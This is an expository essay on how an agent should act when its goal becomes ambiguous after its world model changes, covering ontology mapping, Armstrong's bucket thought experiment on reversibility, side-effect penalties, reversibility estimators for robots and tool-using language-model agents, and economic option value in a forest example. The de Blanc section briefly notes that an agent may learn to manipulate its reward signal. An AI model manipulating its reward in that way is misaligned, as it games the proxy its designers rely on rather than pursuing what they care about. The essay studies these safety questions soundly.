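# Keeping options open when the right interpretation of an agent's values is unknown

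## An agent whose goal can be interpreted in more than one way

In decision theory, an agent is anything that acts to reach a goal, such as a person, a government department, a robot or a computer program. To pursue a goal, an agent needs a model of the world that includes whatever the goal refers to. A program that keeps a room at 20 degrees needs a model that includes temperature, and a forestry agency needs some notion of which land counts as forest. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things, states and relations in its model.

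An agent's ontology changes as it learns. A goal that was clear in the old ontology may have no meaning in the new one, or several meanings that call for different actions. The agent may then know how to pursue each possible meaning without knowing which one is right. It can keep its options open by avoiding irreversible steps, preserving its ability to pursue each meaning, and delaying the choice until the question is clearer. Alternatively, it can immediately take whichever action looks best given its current beliefs.

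The simplest way for a goal to fail is to become undefined. In the essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model consists of everyday objects, and its goal assigns values to arrangements of them. Then a prankster replaces the model with one from modern particle physics. The new model is more accurate, but it contains no coins, so the goal can't assign values to its inputs and the controlling program crashes. Dai thinks people face a similar problem, because human values concern selves, other people and pain, none of which is a basic item in physics. Dai thinks people get by because they keep the everyday ontology and use physics only for particular predictions, but doubts that this would still work in a future of copied or merged minds.

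A crash is easier to notice than a goal that can be translated into the new ontology in more than one way. The LessWrong reference article *Ontology identification* considers a program whose task is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers knew about atoms but not about nuclei. Once the program learns nuclear physics, it seems natural to restate "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons". But carbon-14 also has six protons. It forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, which make it heavier. The original goal doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts, because the original ontology had no neutrons.

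The article compares this to the case of chimpanzees. Someone who cares about persons, and has always thought of them as wholes, learns that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of those parts. Even with every fact about chimpanzee brains, they would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. In borderline cases like these, restating a goal is partly a decision about values. A *value interpretation*, or interpretation for short, is one way of restating an agent's goal in the terms of a given ontology.

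### De Blanc's mapping between ontologies

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, set out the problem formally. His agent has a utility function, which assigns every state in its ontology a number, higher for better states. If the agent replaces its ontology, the function does not apply to the new states. His example is an agent taught classical physics that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms, and then it adopts a quantum ontology that may contain no atoms. De Blanc rejects defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which would avoid the problem because those inputs stay the same whatever the agent believes. He argues that people who build agents care about what happens in the environment, and that a reward signal is only a proxy for this, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

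His own proposal works backwards, from new states to old ones. Call the old ontology O₀, the new one O₁ and the utility function U. The method looks for a map φ that takes each new state *s* to a probability distribution over old states *o*. The new state then receives the average utility of the old states to which it corresponds:

U′(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) · U(*o*), summed over all old states *o*.

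To find φ, de Blanc also defines a map in the opposite direction and adjusts the two together so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. Translating a new state into the old ontology, predicting the result of an action with the old model, and translating the prediction back should give the same result as predicting directly with the new model. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and the predictions of what the agent would see in each state should also match. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and tries to minimize the total by making small improvements from random starting points.

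De Blanc tested this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five. The best map from ten runs matches the right end of the old corridor with the right end of the new one, so the translated goal assigns 1 to that cell and 0 to the others. Most people would agree with this translation. De Blanc concedes that a more strained interpretation might put the agent one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than expected. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" described the same cell in the old corridor but describe different cells in the new one, and the agent never had to specify which one it meant.

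The method does not remove this kind of ambiguity. De Blanc's search found several local optima, maps that no small change could improve, and the best of ten runs may not be the best possible map. Even a perfect search would only find the map that scores best on a criterion the designer picked, and de Blanc calls his method ad hoc. The criterion is also wrong for this purpose because it measures how well two models predict each other, not what made an old state worth wanting.

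Suppose the goal in de Blanc's example had instead been the third cell from the left, which in a corridor of four is also the second from the right. His map sends the middle cell of the new corridor to the old second and third cells with a probability of about one half each, and it sends the new fourth cell entirely to the old third. The translated goal therefore gives 1 to the fourth cell and about 0.5 to the middle one. But the middle cell should get 1 and the fourth 0 if the goal meant "third from the left", and the reverse if it meant "second from the right". The formula returns only one list of values, so an agent acting on it would walk to the fourth cell with no sign that a second interpretation existed.

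Some concepts carry over safely from one model to another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when an agent can be sure that a hidden variable in its own model is a function of the hidden variables in anyone else's. They assume that both models make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and that each model's hidden variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. The agent can then be sure if, and only if, its variable can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets these conditions, at least approximately, when X₁ and X₂ are well-separated portions of the gas, because either portion reveals the temperature and their detailed states are independent once the temperature is fixed. So de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent may find its goal easier to carry over than he feared.

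The theorem requires variables of this sort, which do not always exist. It also requires the two models to make the same predictions about the observables in question, but an agent often changes its ontology because the old one predicted badly. The two corridors, for example, differ in how many steps it takes to walk from end to end. There is no reason to expect a word like "forest" to meet these conditions, and its history suggests that it does not.

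### The forest example

*When is a forest a forest?* (Chazdon, Brancalion and colleagues, 2016) traces how the concept of a forest changed with the purposes of the people who used it. German foresters in the eighteenth century wanted a steady supply of timber, and it did not matter to them whether a forest was natural or planted. In 1948, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a definition suited to assessing timber. Environmental movements in the 1960s took up the idea of forests as natural ecosystems, and in the 1980s concern about the climate led people to see forests also as stores of carbon.

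The differences have practical effects. FAO's definition from 2000 covers land of more than half a hectare with tree crowns over more than 10% of it, if the trees can reach five metres. It includes plantations and temporarily bare land that should return to forest, so a country that replaces natural forest with plantations can report no net loss. Looser thresholds alone added some 300 million hectares, about 10%, to the estimate of the world's forest area. Forest degradation is also still poorly defined, according to a notice in FAO's *Global Forest Resources Assessments* (2025). Chazdon and colleagues write that the distinction between planted and natural forest is "not important" if the aim is to increase carbon stocks and "very important" if the aim is to conserve an ecosystem. They want several definitions, each for its own purpose. That is sensible advice for an agency that knows its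 purpose, but an agent instructed only to protect the forest does not know which purpose the instruction is meant to serve.

An agent might have the goal of protecting a forest. Its first world model marked each piece of land as forest or not forest. Its improved model replaces that single category with records of the mass of living wood, the species present and the age of the trees, which leaves two interpretations of the goal. Under the *biomass interpretation*, protecting the forest means maintaining and increasing the mass of living trees. Under the *species interpretation*, it means preserving the community of plants and animals that lives there now. The agent can either keep the old forest or clear the land and replant it with fast-growing trees.

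The agent's *credence*, the probability it gives to an interpretation or a claim, is 0.8 for the biomass interpretation and 0.2 for the species interpretation. The *expected value* of an action is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability.

| Action | Biomass interpretation (credence 0.8) | Species interpretation (credence 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and replant | +10 | −30 | +2 |
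| Keep the forest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of replanting is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 8 − 6 = +2. Since this is more than 0, an agent that only maximises expected value clears the forest.

Clearing the forest would be a *commitment*, an action after which some interpretations can no longer be served as well as before. It would also be irreversible, because no later action could bring back an equivalent community of species at acceptable cost. Keeping the forest this year commits the agent to much less, because it can still clear the forest next year. If the agent clears the forest, there is a one in five chance that it destroys what it was supposed to protect, and that loss would be three times as large as the gain it hoped for.

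Maximising expected value can lead to the cautious choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with Frank Jackson's case of a doctor who has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. One drug will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of the other two cures it completely and the other kills the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, each of these two drugs has an expected value of 0, so the doctor should choose the safe drug, which has an expected value of 90. In the forest example, clearing the forest has a slightly higher expected value than leaving it, even though the calculation gives full weight to the loss of 30. An agent using the cruder rule of following only the most probable interpretation would also clear the forest, even if the loss under the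 species interpretation were 3,000.

The example assumes that the agent has definite credences. De Blanc's map does not supply them, since its probabilities measure how similarly two states behave. The result also depends on the figures chosen. At a credence of 0.75 in the biomass interpretation, replanting has an expected value of zero, and at any lower credence keeping the forest is the better choice.

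The table also assumes that both interpretations can be measured on a common scale. It treats ten units of biomass value and thirty units of species value as amounts of the same thing, and changing the units in one column could reverse the result. Philosophers who study uncertainty between moral theories face the same difficulty, and some think it can't be overcome, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Others look for cases on which two theories agree and use those to set the exchange rate. Two interpretations of one goal may be easier to compare than two rival moral theories, because they grew out of the same judgements. Paving over the forest, for example, is bad under both interpretations, though that doesn't show it is equally bad under both. The gain of 10 is also stipulated. For carbon stocks, Chazdon and colleagues rate the difference between existing and newly established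 forest as very important, so a real replanting scheme might gain nothing even under the biomass interpretation.

### Hedging or acting now

An agent that hedges does three things. It preserves its abilities by keeping the old forest intact, along with the nursery stock, money and skills that a later replanting would need. It avoids irreversible steps, which here means not clearing the forest. And it delays choosing between the two interpretations while it looks for evidence or asks for instructions. An agent can do some of these things without doing all of them. If it postpones the clearing but lets its nurseries die, it has delayed the choice but lost some of its ability to serve the biomass interpretation. If it decides today in favour of biomass but plants only on bare land elsewhere, it has avoided the irreversible step without delaying the choice.

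*Ontology identification* takes a similar position on artificial agents. When several candidate meanings fit, it favours having the agent ask its programmers and advises against optimising a probability-weighted mix of the candidates, especially when they call for different strategies. The +2 in the forest example is the value of such a mix. Asking can fail, however, because the agent has to recognise its programmers in the new ontology. If it previously defined them as things made of carbon atoms, it may be as unsure about them as about diamonds.

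The case for acting now rests on the standard theory of choice. If an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, they maximise the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that if the agent ought to choose an action if an event occurs, and also if it does not, it ought to choose that action when it does not know whether the event occurs. So if an agent turns down +2 for 0, either its numbers were wrong or it has given up one of the conditions.

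If the species interpretation is right, it is right for every forest. An agent that clears a hundred forests because the table favours clearing will therefore end up with either +1,000 or −3,000, rather than roughly +200. This makes it a weak defence of expected value here to say, as people sometimes do informally, that gains and losses even out over many decisions.

One way to defend the hedge is to keep expected value but add a missing option to the table, which lists only clearing the forest now and keeping it for good. Keeping it for now and deciding later may be worth more than either if the agent can expect to learn something. The other way is to replace expected value with a rule that gives more weight to the worst result. That is a larger step, because such a rule could require the agent to keep the forest even when it has nothing left to learn.

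## Why reversibility depends on how the world is described

To avoid irreversible steps, an agent has to know which steps are irreversible. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong used a thought experiment to argue that physical facts alone can't determine this. A robot's shortest route to its destination runs through a shallow pool. At the edge of the pool is a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. The robot will arrive soonest if it runs straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool.

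Whether the robot can undo the kick depends on what matters about the water. If only the quantity matters, the robot can dip the bucket into the pool and draw out the same amount. If the balance of salts matters, restoring it will take a lot of difficult work. If the exact molecules matter, nobody will ever get them back.

Armstrong's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Taken literally, almost every action is irreversible, because it changes some detail of the world that nobody can put back.
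2. People still treat many actions as reversible. They mean that they can return to a state so similar to the old one that they don't care about the difference.
3. Nothing in the water determines which differences people care about. The bucket could hold ordinary water, water that someone has carefully balanced for an industrial process, or the water from a dead husband's last bath.
4. The robot can't solve the problem by always walking round the bucket. Any action does great and permanent harm under some utility function, so a robot that avoided all such harm would do nothing at all. Sometimes it should kick the bucket, because nobody cares about the contents and there is something to gain.
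5. A measure of reversibility therefore has to include some information about human preferences.

Armstrong doesn't think it has to include all of them, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small effect.

A fully cautious robot couldn't even stand still, because standing still also does permanent harm under some utility function. No robot could therefore obey a ban on permanent harm that covered every conceivable utility function. But an agent with a short list of interpretations doesn't face this problem. In the forest example, keeping the forest for another year does little harm under either interpretation. The agent has this safe choice only because its list leaves out other goals, such as having bare ground by the spring, and leaving them out was a judgement about values.

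### Reversibility under a description

A description *D* groups the exact states of the world into classes and treats all the states in a class as the same. *D*(*x*) is the class that contains the state *x*. An action that takes an agent from state *x* to state *y* is reversible under *D* if some sequence of further actions leads from *y* to a state in *D*(*x*), which need not be *x* itself.

Another description, *D*′, refines *D* if it splits some of *D*'s classes into smaller ones and leaves the rest unchanged. Then *D*′(*x*) lies inside *D*(*x*), so every route from *y* back to *D*′(*x*) also leads back to *D*(*x*). An action that is reversible under *D*′ is therefore reversible under *D*. But refining a description can make a reversible action irreversible, because every route from *y* back to *D*(*x*) may end in a part of it that lies outside *D*′(*x*). Every action is reversible under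 a description with only one class, and every action is irreversible under a description that records the date.

In automated planning, the definition of reversibility depends on which facts are used to describe the world. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines a state as a set of facts from a fixed list, and an action as reversible if some sequence of actions restores exactly the facts that held before. Its smallest example has one fact, an action that removes it and an action that adds it. If that fact is "the bucket is full", emptying the bucket is reversible because the robot can fill it again. If the list also includes "the water in the bucket is the bath water", which emptying the bucket removes and no action restores, then emptying the bucket is irreversible, even though the bucket and the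 robot haven't changed.

The result assumes that the agent has the same actions under both descriptions. It concerns whether a route back exists, not whether the agent can find one, which a finer description may make easier. Faber and colleagues study a strict kind of reversibility, in which a single sequence of actions must work from every starting state. Filling the bucket fails this test because the bucket ends up full whether it started empty or full, and no single sequence leads back to both states. An agent with a record of the earlier state would know whether to empty it. Detailed records make a restoration easier to plan, though they also reveal more ways it can fall short.

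In physics the dependence seems to run the other way. *How reversibility becomes irreversible* (Brigham, 2026) describes a framework in which the microscopic laws run equally well in both directions and irreversibility appears only when an observer uses a coarser description that ignores detail. But the framework measures how well an observer can infer an earlier state from a later one, while the definition above concerns what an agent can bring about. For example, a robot can't reverse the motion of every molecule in a pool, even if the equations allow it.

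In the forest example, each detail added to the model makes clearing the land harder to undo. If the model only distinguishes "forest" from "not forest", using FAO's definition, land that is cleared and replanted never stops being forest. If it also records the mass of living wood, clearing changes the state, but the new trees eventually replace what was lost. If it records the species present, fast-growing trees are not enough, and someone would have to reintroduce the old plants and animals. If it also records lineages, the lines of descent that have lived in this particular forest, even reintroduction fails because the new animals come from other populations, unless someone finds a way to revive an extinct line.

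An agent with the coarse model could clear the forest believing it could undo this, and discover its mistake only when its ontology improved. To guard against this, it can use a description fine enough for every interpretation on its list. Anything reversible under that description is reversible under each interpretation, but checking the interpretations one at a time isn't enough. Suppose that within fifty years the cleared land could regain either its old mass of wood, as a plantation, or its old species, as young woodland, but not both. Clearing would then be reversible under each interpretation alone but irreversible under the two together. Each interpretation the agent adds can make more of its actions irreversible, which brings it closer to Armstrong's robot that does nothing.

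### The replies to Armstrong

One method Armstrong criticised was attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Alex Turner, who developed it, replied that the method is meant to stop an agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get it to do what they want, not to ensure literal reversibility. This purpose doesn't require anyone to decide whether molecules matter. Turner expected the robot to walk round the bucket, since kicking it would affect most goals, and saw no real risk in that.

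This is a concession that the method doesn't tell the three buckets apart, because the robot walks around all of them. Armstrong agreed that the detour is harmless here, but replied that an agent never willing to kick a bucket can't act at all. Turner also pointed out that the method can use goals defined over the agent's sensory inputs, and so needs no ontology. However, sensory inputs also group states into classes, so a robot that can't detect salt can't have a goal that depends on it. Another commenter observed that choosing a vocabulary that can't express some preferences is already a partial choice of preferences.

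Victoria Krakovna, who also works on measures of side effects, proposed handling the difference with weights. If the robot has to put out a fire on the far side of the pool, its designers can give the penalty a low weight relative to the task, and the robot will kick the bucket. They can also give more weight to particular states or goals, so that losing the bath water is penalized more than losing tap water. Krakovna suggested that an agent could infer some of these weights from how people had arranged things before it arrived. Using such weights means accepting Armstrong's conclusion, since they carry information about preferences, and Armstrong said that he and Krakovna fully agreed. The remaining disagreement is over how much information the agent needs, and Krakovna argued that it needs less than it would to learn human values in full.

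A third reply proposed a method that needs no information about what people want. Under most goals, the exact molecules are irrelevant, and losing a useful mixture costs about as much as making it again. An agent that averaged over many goals would therefore take more care with expensive water than with cheap water. The reply's author was very unsure that the method works this way. If it does, it protects the industrial water but not the bath water, which matters under hardly any goals except those of one bereaved person. What counts as "most" goals also depends on how someone chooses the collection of goals.

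One commenter proposed a description based on physics, which would keep the quantities that help predict the future, such as total energy, and ignore the rest. A small difference in salt would then matter if the water was going into a reactor that might explode. Armstrong answered that which states people count as the same varies too much for this to work. Someone who just needs some liquid would accept purple alcohol in the bucket, while someone who is mourning would accept no change.

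### Kinds of irreversible loss

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein came to a similar view from environmental law. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he wrote that whether an act is irreversible "depends on how it is characterized". Every act is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough. For example, a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. People who warn of irreversible harm don't object to every act, so they must mean something more specific, and Sunstein's discussion helps to separate three things they might mean.

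*Physical irreversibility* means that no available action can restore the earlier state, as with a death or, so far, the extinction of a species. Permanence alone is no reason for caution. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein notes, but it doesn't call for special precautions.

*Practical irreversibility* is a matter of degree, because it depends on how difficult or expensive restoration is. People can restore some lost forests, at a cost that ranges from moderate to prohibitive. The obstacle isn't always money. Sunstein cites an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, that officials are less likely to abandon a project when it is nearly complete. A half-built road through a forest may therefore stay even if it would be easy to remove.

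Whether a change counts as reversible also depends on how long people are willing to wait. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of these terms. They distinguish a relative sense, in which a change is irreversible on some timescale that matters to people, from a categorical sense, in which it can never be reversed. In the relative sense, the loss of a forest that needs eighty years to regain its biomass is irreversible for an agency that plans twenty years ahead, but reversible for one that plans a hundred years ahead. About three quarters of the articles gave no definition, and nearly a fifth left the timescale vague or omitted it.

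Finally, some losses cannot be compensated. Some people value a wild river for its origins and history, so no artificial copy, however good, would replace it for them. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable even when remedies exist, if they are not enough. Armstrong's bath water is a clear case, since a chemically perfect replacement would comfort nobody. Sunstein adds that such goods are not infinitely valuable, because people regularly pay limited amounts to protect them. The −30 in the forest example can therefore stand for what the agent would give up to prevent the loss, even if no amount of timber would make up for it.

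An agent can also face irreversible losses whichever way it chooses. Sunstein mentions a court order against a logging road. If the order kept crews from removing diseased trees, the infection could spread through national forests. Blocking the road is therefore a safe way to wait only if the forests survive the infection.

### Predicting whether an action can be undone

Nobody can list in advance every irreversible action that a robot might take, so researchers have tried to make agents learn to recognise them. An early attempt came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, defined the degree of reversibility of an action *a* in a state *s* as

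φ(*s*, *a*) = sup over π of P(the agent returns to *s* | it takes *a* in *s*, then follows π),

where π is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, and "sup" selects the highest probability that any policy can achieve or approach. In a world without chance, this is always 0 or 1.

The chance that an agent will return to an earlier state is hard to calculate exactly, but the order of events can serve as a substitute. A neural network is trained to look at two observations from the agent's experience and guess which came first. If it is confident about the order, as it might be with a tree and its stump, the change between them is probably hard to reverse. A proof shows that the probability of the old state coming after the new one is at least half the true chance that the agent, under its current policy, will return. A value near zero therefore means that the agent will hardly ever undo the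 action, but a high value doesn't prove that it can.

The method worked well in small simulated worlds. In one, grass turned brown when the agent stepped on it, and the agent learned to keep to a stone path even though the task didn't penalize spoiling the grass. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where pushing a box against a wall can make a level unsolvable, an agent penalized for irreversible moves learned to solve all 1,000 levels in a set. But an agent that habitually does things in the same order can cause the network to make errors. The network's judgments also depend on what it observes. If the grass had stayed green while its roots died, the pictures before and after would have looked alike, and the network would have had no evidence that the step was irreversible.

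Later researchers tried to repair or replace this estimate. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that a fixed time window misses long routes back and that one threshold doesn't suit every situation. It proposes an estimate that the agent updates as it acts, along with a way to roll back missteps. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) point out that the order of events can't distinguish an object that has fallen out of a robot's reach from one resting safely on the table, because both lie still.

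Their own test uses a simulator, which can save a state, search for a way back to the task's starting conditions and then restore the saved state. The search results serve as training labels, although a failed search doesn't strictly prove that there is no way back. On a task where a robot arm pushes a cube near the edge of a table, the trained predictor ranked an irreversible state above a recoverable one at least about 98% of the time in all but the easiest setting. This didn't prevent the falls. In the hardest setting, the cube was lost in 95% of trials with or without the predictor, because the arm couldn't reach round to stop it. In a simpler navigation task with a moderate hazard, the same approach cut the rate of permanent trapping from 63% to zero.

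The same question arises for agents built on language models, which take actions such as cancelling a booking or editing a file. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a person write down, for each tool, which other tool undoes it and what is lost in undoing it. An exact inverse scores up to 1, a compensating action with a loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores less, and an irreversible action scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the system blocks anything below 0.8. In simulated customer service, this raised the average task reward of four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, but lowered it for the two strongest. Reward improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Reward doesn't measure how much harm the blocking prevented, but the drops in reward fit Armstrong's warning that an agent that refuses irreversible actions may fail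 at its job.

Whether a tool's effect can be reversed can depend on the situation in which the tool is used. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. Its documented undo command reversed an ordinary save completely by their measure, but when a merge of two versions was pending, the same command lost the record of the merge. Their experiments count against giving each tool a fixed label, and against the view in *Revisable by Design* (2026) that the share of reversible actions in a task is a structural property, known before the agent starts. Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". When Sufi reviewed 148 of these labels with an AI assistant, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, partly because the two sets rested on different assumptions about who might have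 seen a change and who could reverse it.

Waghmare and Sufi also found that a perfect return to the old state can do damage. In one test, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed the other person's work. Likewise, a forestry agency that put a forest back exactly as it was ten years ago would have to remove whatever people had planted or built there since.

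## What it is worth to keep a choice open

An agent that knows a step is irreversible still has to work out how much it would gain by delaying it. In the forest example, this means putting a value on the third choice that the table leaves out, which is to keep the forest this year and decide next year.

In the 1970s, economists worked out what this third possibility is worth. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examines a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages choose irreversible projects too often, even if they don't mind risk. This happens because they plan as if they would never know more than they do today.

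### A model with two periods

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) sets out the idea in a small model. In period 1 an agent either preserves a forest (*x*₁ = 0) or clears it (*x*₁ = 1). If it preserves the forest, it chooses again in period 2, between *x*₂ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1. If it clears the forest, *x*₂ must be 1. The value of each course of action depends on a fact θ that the agent doesn't know in period 1. In the forest example, θ is the correct interpretation of the goal. The value of what happens in period 1 is *u*₁(*x*₁), and the value of what happens in period 2, discounted to the present, is *u*₂(*x*₁, *x*₂, θ).

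What preserving the forest is worth in period 1 depends on what the agent expects to be able to do afterwards. In these formulas E stands for the expected value and "max" for the best choice of *x*₂:

- If the agent will learn θ and then choose, the value is Vˡ(0) = *u*₁(0) + E[max *u*₂(0, *x*₂, θ)].
- If it can choose again but will learn nothing, the value is Vᵖ(0) = *u*₁(0) + max E[*u*₂(0, *x*₂, θ)].
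- If it has to choose now or never, the value is Vⁿ(0) = *u*₁(0) + E[*u*₂(0, 0, θ)].

The formulas for Vˡ and Vᵖ differ only in whether the average over θ is taken before or after choosing the best action. An agent that learns θ can pick the best action for each possible θ, so the average comes last. An agent that learns nothing has to pick one action for all cases, so the average comes first. Learning can't lower the value, because the agent could always ignore what it learned. Clearing the forest now is worth the same amount, V(1), in all three cases, because it leaves nothing to choose later.

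The *net present value* (NPV) of clearing is V(1) − Vⁿ(0), the figure that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis produces. The *simple option value* (SOV) is Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0). It is the worth of being able to clear the forest later, without any new information. The *quasi-option value* (QOV) is Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), the worth of the expected learning, given that the agent postpones the clearing. The agent should clear the forest now only if

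NPV > QOV + SOV.

By definition, QOV and SOV add up to Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), so the rule requires V(1) to be greater than Vˡ(0), meaning that clearing now has to be better than waiting and then choosing well.

### The forest example with full learning

Suppose keeping the forest for one period is worth 0 under both interpretations, and after this period the agent learns for certain which interpretation is right. Its discount factor, β, is 0.9, so a gain next period is worth nine tenths of the same gain now. The agent will then clear the forest and gain 10 if the biomass interpretation is right, or keep the forest if the species interpretation is right.

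| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clear now, V(1) | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
| Keep for good, Vⁿ(0) | | 0 |
| Wait without learning, Vᵖ(0) | 0.9 × 2 | 1.8 |
| Wait and learn, Vˡ(0) | 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) | 7.2 |
| Net present value | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| Simple option value | 1.8 − 0 | 1.8 |
| Quasi-option value | 7.2 − 1.8 | 5.4 |

QOV and SOV come to 7.2, more than the 2 expected from clearing now, so the agent waits. Waiting reduces the expected gain of 8 from clearing in the right circumstances by a tenth, or 0.8, but avoids a one-in-five chance of losing 30, an expected loss of 6. Without discounting, waiting would be worth 8, so it beats clearing now for any discount factor above 0.25 (0.25 × 8 = 2).

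The agent also needs to be much more confident before it clears the forest. When its only alternative was to keep the forest for good, it needed a credence above 0.75 in the biomass interpretation. With the chance to learn next year, it needs a credence above 30/31, or about 0.97.

The QOV of 5.4 comes entirely from the bad case, since 0.9 × 0.2 × 30 = 5.4. A larger gain under the biomass interpretation would raise NPV and increase the loss from delay, but it would not change QOV. Economists call this pattern the "bad news principle": an irreversible step is worth delaying only because the agent might otherwise regret it.

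### The Dixit–Pindyck value

The word "option" comes from finance, where an option gives its holder the right to make a trade later without having to make it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the theory of such options to investment projects. Their option value (DPOV) compares the best an agent can do if it may act now or later with the best it can do if it must act now or never:

DPOV = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}.

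In the forest example, the DPOV is 7.2 − 2 = 5.2, which is the most the agent should give up to keep the choice open for a period. The agent should wait if the DPOV is positive, and if it is zero, can use the ordinary rule of looking only at the sign of NPV. Fisher argued in 2000 that QOV and DPOV were equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they are not, and Traeger worked out the exact relation between the two. QOV measures what learning adds to waiting, while DPOV measures what waiting with learning adds to the best immediate decision.

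The difference matters most when NPV is negative. At a credence of 0.7 in the biomass interpretation, clearing now is worth 7 − 9 = −2, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Waiting is better than clearing by 8.3, but the DPOV is only 6.3, because an agent that could not wait would have kept the forest and avoided the loss of 2.

This case also shows that option value doesn't always favour conservation. An agency with a credence of 0.7 that had to decide today would protect the forest permanently, and would give up 6.3 by doing so. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the general point using the example of a forest that could become farmland. Waiting is never worse than committing to preserve the forest for ever, because an agency that waits can still preserve it next year.

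QOV is easy to misuse. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher introduced it as a correction for decision-makers who ignore future learning, rather like a tax on development. An agent that forgot it was going to learn would compare 1.8 with 2 and clear the forest. Subtracting 5.4 from the value of clearing would make it compare 1.8 with −3.4 and wait, which is the right decision. But an agent that already expects to learn does not need this correction. Its 7.2 already includes the 5.4, so adding 5.4 again would count the same benefit twice. For the same reason, the OECD chapter describes QOV as the benefit of a better way of making decisions, not as one of the benefits people get from a forest, such as timber or clean water.

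*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that QOV is also not quite the same as the value of information. In the forest example, the value of information is 5.2, because an agent that will learn can get 7.2 and an agent that won't can get 2 by clearing at once. QOV is slightly larger because it is the difference between 7.2 and the 1.8 that an uninformed agent would get by waiting, rather than the 2 it could get by clearing.

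There are few estimates of how large these values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. They could have the improvement now, or wait a year and learn more about what it was worth to them. The implied cost of committing now was more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement. But in a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, QOV mattered much less than getting the ordinary values of forest and farmland right.

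### Does learning always favour waiting?

In the forest example, waiting is worth 0.2 less than clearing to an agent that expects to learn nothing, but 5.2 more to one that expects to learn. Economists call this shift towards the more flexible choice the *irreversibility effect*. In an all-or-nothing choice like this one, where learning doesn't depend on what the agent does, expecting to learn never makes the flexible choice less attractive relative to the alternative.

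The value of keeping a choice open may still be too small to change the decision. A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving, which can be negative even though quasi-option value cannot. Traeger gives the example of a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Its net present value is 1, its simple option value is β (the discount factor), and its quasi-option value is half of β. If β is 0.6, the two option values add up to only 0.9, so the agent should start at once, even though it has a one-in-two chance of losing its money and could learn the outcome by waiting. Arrow and Fisher thought that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and that the agent should then weigh benefits against costs as usual. They never claimed that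 irreversible actions are always wrong.

A more serious difficulty is that some facts can be learned only by acting. Freeman pointed this out, as did Miller and Lad in the same year. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that the irreversibility effect can fail in such cases of *dependent learning*. If the only way to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California is to drill, the value of knowing is a reason to drill some wells. Fisher and Hanemann doubted that this was typical, because in most disputes over development the main unknown is the environmental cost, or the benefit of preservation, and research can reduce that uncertainty while the land stays as it is. For example, biologists can test wild plants for medicinal uses without anyone building on the site.

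Even when an agent learns only by acting, the right amount of action depends on how quickly it learns. Suppose the agent in the forest example learns nothing unless it clears part of the forest, and that all values are proportional to area. If clearing a tenth of the forest is enough to settle the question, the agent gets 0.1 × 2 from the cleared plot and 0.9 × 7.2 from the rest, for a total of 6.68. This is much better than clearing the whole forest now (2) or leaving it untouched until next year (1.8).

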